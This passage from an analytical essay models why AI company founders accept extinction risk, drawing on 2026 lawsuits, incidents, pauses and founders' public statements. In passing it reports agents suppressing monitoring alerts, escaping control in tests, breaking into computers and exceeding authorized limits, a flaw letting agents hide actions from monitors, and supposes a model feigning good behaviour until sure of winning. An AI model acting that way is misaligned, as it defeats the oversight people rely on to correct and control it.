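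Other lawsuits have less to do with extinction. At least eight American states allege that ChatGPT has harmed children and given adults dangerous medical advice, and British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A company could respond to these serious accusations by making its chatbot more careful with teenagers, without learning anything about how to control a more capable system.

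Fear of ruin can even lead a builder to choose the wrong precaution. Suppose a project carries a 30% risk of a survivable disaster and a 10% risk of extinction. The company can afford either research that halves both risks or filters that prevent nine tenths of the survivable disasters but don't reduce the risk of extinction. The next table shows what going ahead is worth to the builder and bystander from the first and fifth rows of the earlier table.

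| Precaution | Survivable disaster | Extinction | Value to the builder | Value to the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 9.5 | 6.57 |
| Research | 15% | 5% | 12.4 | 7.44 |
| Filters | 3% | 10% | 13.3 | 7.38 |

The builder chooses the filters because ruin and death are almost equally bad for them, and the filters minimize the total chance of either. The bystander would keep half their income in the survivable disaster, so they worry more about extinction and would choose the research. Both are better off with the filters than with no precaution, but because the builder also fears ruin, the risk of extinction is twice what it would be under the bystander's choice.

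Warnings must also come before the catastrophe. A model that makes clumsy attempts to escape frightens its builder, who then has a chance to fix the problem. If a more capable model behaved well until it was sure of winning, the builder would get no warning. Years without an accident could then make the builder less afraid while the danger grew.

Fear of punishment may also lead companies to hide their failures. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public. OpenAI says its efforts since Hugging Face have been "extensive and transparent", and it has published detailed technical reports. But the complaint uses some of the company's own publications as evidence against it, including a report that agents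 had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a company that never looked for such behaviour would have given California less evidence to use.

The Medicare breach shows how long a warning can take to reach the people affected. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the June incident internally by 12 August but didn't notify the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September. It wrote to an address meant for public tip-offs, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for another nine days. The delay could have been due to caution or poor organisation rather than concealment, but the portal remained vulnerable for nearly three months.

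Compulsory reporting helps only if hiding an incident is risky enough. A selfish builder with a one-in-five chance of getting caught will report an incident only if the penalty for hiding it is more than five times what the builder would lose by reporting it. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents. A company that already reports its failures has good reason to want its rivals to do the same.

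Punishing builders can also make them more reckless if they stay in charge. If a first disaster cuts a builder's consumption to one hundredth of the average, the builder's life is worth only 1.4. The builder would then accept a 91% risk of extinction for another project that could raise their consumption to ten thousand times the average. A court that took away a founder's fortune would therefore also need to take away control of the company.

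### Alive but no longer in control

A builder might also survive and live comfortably but lose control of the AI. For example, a government could seize the system and give the founders a pension. Suppose success has a 50% chance of ending this way, in which case the builder gets only the same tenfold gain as everyone else. With γ = 1, the builder's break-even probability falls from 61% to 49%, while the bystander's stays at 28%.

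The same calculation applies if the AI itself takes over but keeps everyone alive and well fed. The builder loses a fortune, while the bystander loses no money. The gap is even larger for a founder who hoped to decide how the AI was used, since most bystanders never expected to have much say. But plenty of people would hate to live under a machine that no election could remove, however well it treated them, and they would consider this outcome worse than the calculation implies.

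A builder who fears losing control to the AI has a selfish reason to make it obedient, which should also make extinction less likely. But a builder who fears losing control to a government might hide how capable the system is, or rush to finish it before officials understand what it can do, which could make extinction more likely.

### Outcomes worse than death

The worst outcome considered so far for a builder is death, which has a value of zero. Surviving might be worse if an AI kept people alive in misery, or if a ruler with an obedient AI held them in inescapable servitude. Such a life would have a value below zero, so the builder could lose more than by dying.

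Suppose there is a 1% chance of an outcome with a value of −60, as bad as ten ordinary lives are good. If it would happen to everybody, the builder's break-even probability of extinction falls from 61% to 56% and the bystander's from 28% to just under 20%. The bystander's falls further because they have less to gain from success. Even with no risk of extinction, the bystander would refuse the project at a 3.4% chance of this outcome, while the builder would accept a 12% chance.

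The −60 is invented, and nobody knows the right number. Unlike death, a very long life has no obvious limit to how bad it could be. Someone who thinks such a life could be a million times worse than death might refuse to build advanced AI because of a tiny chance of it, and we have no good way to show they are wrong.

People also disagree about how likely these outcomes are. In an online discussion of Bostrom's surgery argument, one critic said Bostrom had left these outcomes out, and thought lasting servitude was a typical result when powerful people succeeded in making AI obey them. Another commenter replied that the economic reason for servitude would disappear once machines were better than people at everything, and that if the powerful were merely selfish, they might give everyone a luxurious life because it would cost them almost nothing. The critic doubted this because some people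 enjoy dominating others and would pay to do it.

If the critic is right, the builder and the bystander don't share this danger. An AI that tortured everyone would be as bad for its builder as for anyone else, but a builder who ruled the world through an obedient AI would count that as success. The risk of that outcome would give a selfish builder no reason to stop, even if every bystander found the risk intolerable.

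## What AI builders have said and done

To test the argument against real builders, we need to know how much risk they think they are taking. Several have given a number, but hardly any of those numbers are estimates of extinction alone.

### The numbers and what they cover

Yudkowsky and Soares quote Dario Amodei as giving a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That includes extinction but could also include a collapse with hundreds of millions of survivors. Häggström traces the figure to a 2023 interview, although Shontell (2026) still gave it as Amodei's view in September 2026, in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*.

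By then Amodei preferred not to give a number. When CNN asked him for the chance that AI would kill everyone, he said that "a 10% chance" made it sound like a roll of the dice. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he thought the risk would be very low if the industry took the right paths and perhaps higher than 10% if it took the wrong ones. He added that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge. Thinking this way is reasonable for someone who can influence the path, but a bystander also needs to know how likely the wrong path is. For example, if the risk were 1% on a good path and 40% on a bad one, and both paths were equally likely, the overall risk would be 20.5%.

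Elon Musk's estimate of the risk from AI is 10% to 20%, but accounts differ on which outcome it covers. IBTimes UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years* (2026) reports that he repeated the range to The Economist in July 2026 as the chance of a severe outcome. NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026) says the interviewer suggested the range and Musk didn't deny it. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz said in September that Musk had given him the same range for the destruction of humanity.

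Sam Altman refuses to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In July he said that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, but he didn't rule it out, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In September he said that he didn't know how anyone could estimate a 10% chance of extinction, and that a risk of 10%, 8% or 6% would be unacceptable. He believed that companies could avoid taking any of those risks, according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026).

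Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, doesn't seem to have given a number for the chance of extinction either. In 2023 he signed an open letter about the risk of extinction, as Altman and Amodei did. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) credits him with the first proposal for an industry-wide body to test the most advanced models. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

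In November, Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). That includes people being killed, enslaved or caught up in the damage, so it isn't a 20% chance of extinction. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for extinction, but he doesn't run the company.

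### What would justify a risk of 10% or 25%

An already rich builder with γ = 2 who cares only about money and their own survival should refuse any risk of extinction above about 1 in 7,000. Amodei's lowest figure is 700 times that. Even if only one in a hundred of the catastrophes he had in mind would kill everyone, the risk of extinction would be 1 in 1,000. That is still seven times the limit, so a builder who goes ahead at such odds must have some reason other than money and their own survival.

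The table shows how strong each reason would have to be on its own. The figures are original calculations for a builder who starts with a thousand times the average consumption, would gain another thousandfold, and has 40 years left to live. γ is 2 in every row except the first.

| Reason for going ahead | Enough for a 10% risk | Enough for a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Less aversion to risk | γ of 1.18 or lower | γ of 1.05 or lower |
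| Power or glory | Makes life one ninth better | Makes life one third better |
| A longer life | 4.4 extra years | 13.3 extra years |
| Concern for others, who each gain tenfold | Everyone else together matters 3.3 times as much as the builder | Never enough |
| Rivals would build it anyway | Builder adds less than 4 in a million to the risk | Builder adds less than 3 in a million |

A longer life is probably the most believable of these. Anyone who expects AI to cure cancer could reasonably hope for four more years of life, and Amodei has written about a century of scientific progress in a decade.

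The excuse about rivals is the hardest to believe, because a leading company is unlikely to add so little danger. A founder who gives it probably has another reason, such as power, or cares more about money than γ = 2 implies.

A builder who thinks the risk is below 1 in 7,000 doesn't need any of these reasons. Altman may think something like this, since he calls a 6% risk unacceptable yet carries on, confident that the companies can avoid it. His position is consistent, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know when it is low enough.

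### Musk's reasons

Musk was unusually open about why he joined the AI race in June 2025 remarks quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares. He said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real, but then realized that it was happening whether he took part or not, and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This is the excuse that rivals will build AI anyway, but it also suggests that he would hate to be left out.

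Musk went on to say that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". The earlier calculations leave out this wish, because they treat an outcome in which everyone dies as worth nothing. Suppose that seeing advanced AI arrive, however it turned out, were worth a tenth as much to him as the rest of his life. That alone would justify a 10% risk, and if it were worth a fifth as much, it would justify 20%. Bystanders would see it too, but few of them would accept that much risk to do so.

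In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He added that he sometimes thinks "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", according to NDTV. A stop button would stop his rivals too, so someone who joined the race only because others would go ahead anyway should want to press it. Musk was thinking aloud and said "perhaps", but if he meant it, competition doesn't explain his willingness to accept a risk that he himself may put at 10% to 20%.

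He does support some precautions. According to Cumhuriyet (2026), he proposed at a conference in September that the leading companies test one another's models before release. Asked whether we would all be dead in ten years, he joked that we were all going to die some day anyway. Bostrom makes much the same point with equations in his argument about surgery.

### Optimism, habit and half-belief

Yudkowsky and Soares think the incentive explanation is overstated, and incomplete even for Musk. They put more weight on habit, among other things, and compare AI researchers to anaesthetists, who by the 1950s were losing between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000. The rate stayed there for more than two decades because it looked good by the standards of surgery. Simple monitoring standards later cut it about a hundredfold. Researchers who swap estimates of doom at work could plausibly become numb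 in the same way. But the anaesthetists weren't risking their own lives, so their example only shows that people can get used to a risk to others.

They also blame optimism, which is common among people who start companies. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 new business owners for *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*. Of these, 81% put their chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third thought they were certain to succeed. The owners were less hopeful about similar businesses run by other people.

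In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) ran an experiment in which players decided whether to enter a market that had room for only a few winners. More players entered when winning depended on their own skill than when it depended on luck, and many entered even though they expected the average entrant to lose money. Several AI founders may similarly believe that most companies would handle superintelligence badly and that theirs is the exception.

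These studies involve savings and small prizes, so we can't use them to estimate how far an AI founder underestimates the chance of extinction. But even a modest error could matter. A rich builder with γ = 2 who cares a great deal about other people would accept a risk of up to 13%. If the true risk is 30% and the builder thinks it is 10%, the builder will go ahead with a project they would reject if they knew the odds.

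Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some founders don't really believe their own warnings. Shortly before helping to found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He also said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone picturing their friends' deaths would talk like that.

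Events in 2026 give this suggestion some support. According to OKDiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026), Altman said that the intrusion at Hugging Face was the first safety incident he had felt viscerally, though he had known the argument for at least eleven years. But he was also under investigation, which gave him good reason to sound shaken.

In 2023 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, dismissed fears of an AI takeover, though they had as much to gain as anyone from making AI sound powerful. This counts against the suspicion that AI builders' warnings were marketing.

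The last explanation Yudkowsky and Soares offer is selection. In 2015 a person who said that superintelligence would destroy the world, and that this was unacceptable, mostly got puzzled looks. OpenAI's founders were instead people who had found some way to believe that things would be fine. Selection could also favor people who enjoy risk or want power, which would support the self-interest argument. If founders differ this much from other people, we can learn little about them from an average γ.

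Häggström puts more weight than they do on distrust between companies. DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of everyone. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI in turn distrusted OpenAI. Of his four explanations, this history best supports the belief that humanity will be better off if one's own company builds superintelligence first. He illustrates the thought that someone else would build it anyway with Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". But he stresses that none of the four is an excuse. Someone who takes the profit because others would build it anyway is like a person who always cheats because everyone else might.

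In his 2026 essay, Häggström guesses that glory and ambition probably motivate Amodei more than commercial incentives do. He bases this on Amodei's writing, especially a heroic closing passage about humanity finding the strength to prevail, which is weak evidence of anyone's motives. Still, by the table's figures, glory would have to make a founder's life only a ninth better to justify a 10% risk, and being remembered as the person who ended cancer might well do that.

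The explanations imply different responses to new evidence. A founder who is too optimistic, or only half believes in the danger, should slow down when an accident makes the danger vivid. A founder who has already accepted the danger for a large enough reward should carry on, unless the accident raises their estimate of the risk above what they will tolerate.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic made a pause less likely by dropping its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The self-interest model predicts this decision, but a founder who sincerely thought rivals were more reckless would have done the same.

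*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for about two weeks in August and moved resources to safety. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access, and the company paused again. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

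Three days before it resumed frontier training, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that continuing any such training run should require structured safety documentation. It described full safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, as a goal. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

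Pauses like these fit almost every explanation. A selfish founder might want one to avoid a lawsuit or an early death, and a caring founder would want one to protect other people. OpenAI also gave up little by pausing. Its two pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and the first covered only part of its training. The pauses do show that the company responds to frightening evidence, as we would expect if optimism or half-belief had been part of the problem.

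OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests. But OpenAI was already in trouble over agents that broke into other people's computers, so it had an obvious selfish reason to hold back a model that might do it again. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

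Anthropic's decision to delay the main training of its next model from November to January is the strongest evidence against simple selfishness. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, and said that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Nobody had forced the company to do this, and its rivals hadn't agreed to wait.

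The delay is less impressive given the risk. If safety research reduces a 10% risk of extinction by a tenth each year, six weeks of it removes about 0.12 percentage points. That barely changes a founder's own odds, but across the world's population it would save nearly ten million lives in expectation. A builder who really feared a 10% risk would have reason to wait much longer. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January, and that smaller-scale research was continuing meanwhile.

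Diminishing marginal utility could also explain the delay, since the founders had just sold some of their shares for cash. But a founder with γ = 2 would be so cautious that they would resume in January only if they thought the risk had fallen to a tiny fraction of 1%. Amodei was also already calling for a slower pace before the share sale.

Anthropic sped up its AI development while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic had invited the researchers in and given them sensitive data, which a company trying to hide its speed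 wouldn't do.

### Calls for limits on everyone

Amodei wrote in September that the industry must slow down how quickly it improves its models. Altman and Musk publicly agreed within hours. On 30 November Amodei asked for a law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, reports that he suggested compulsory risk assessments and audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence. Hassabis backed a call from Britain's prime minister for a global pact to keep humans in control.

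The self-interest model predicts calls like these from builders who would like everyone to stop but would lose by stopping alone. We would also expect caring founders to ask for the same rules, and founders who wanted to keep competitors out might do so too. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, attributes that last motive to Amodei's plan. He says large laboratories can absorb the costs of the rules but startups can't.

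Sacks has a point about audits, but the compulsory wait would most hurt companies whose models already speed up their research, including Anthropic. A founder interested only in keeping startups out could have proposed the audits without the wait. Still, a company gives up little by asking for a law until one passes, and as of early December Congress hadn't passed one. The companies were operating under a voluntary accord from September. They have voluntarily done a little of what they ask for. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to admit at least some outside evaluators.

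Employees are another test of the model, because they share the danger but most have much less to gain than the founders and much less say in decisions. With γ = 1, they should want to stop at a lower risk than the founders would. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. This fits the model, but people who work with the systems every day may see more that frightens them, and those who talk to reporters may not be typical.

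Founders with very different financial stakes have acted alike, which counts against a version of the argument based only on money. Altman, who has no direct stake in OpenAI, signed the same proposal as Brockman, whose stake is enormous, and both are still building. If money were the main reason to accept the danger, Altman should have been the first to leave. Leaving would mean losing his power over the technology and perhaps his chance to make it safer, and his conduct so far fits a wish to keep either one.
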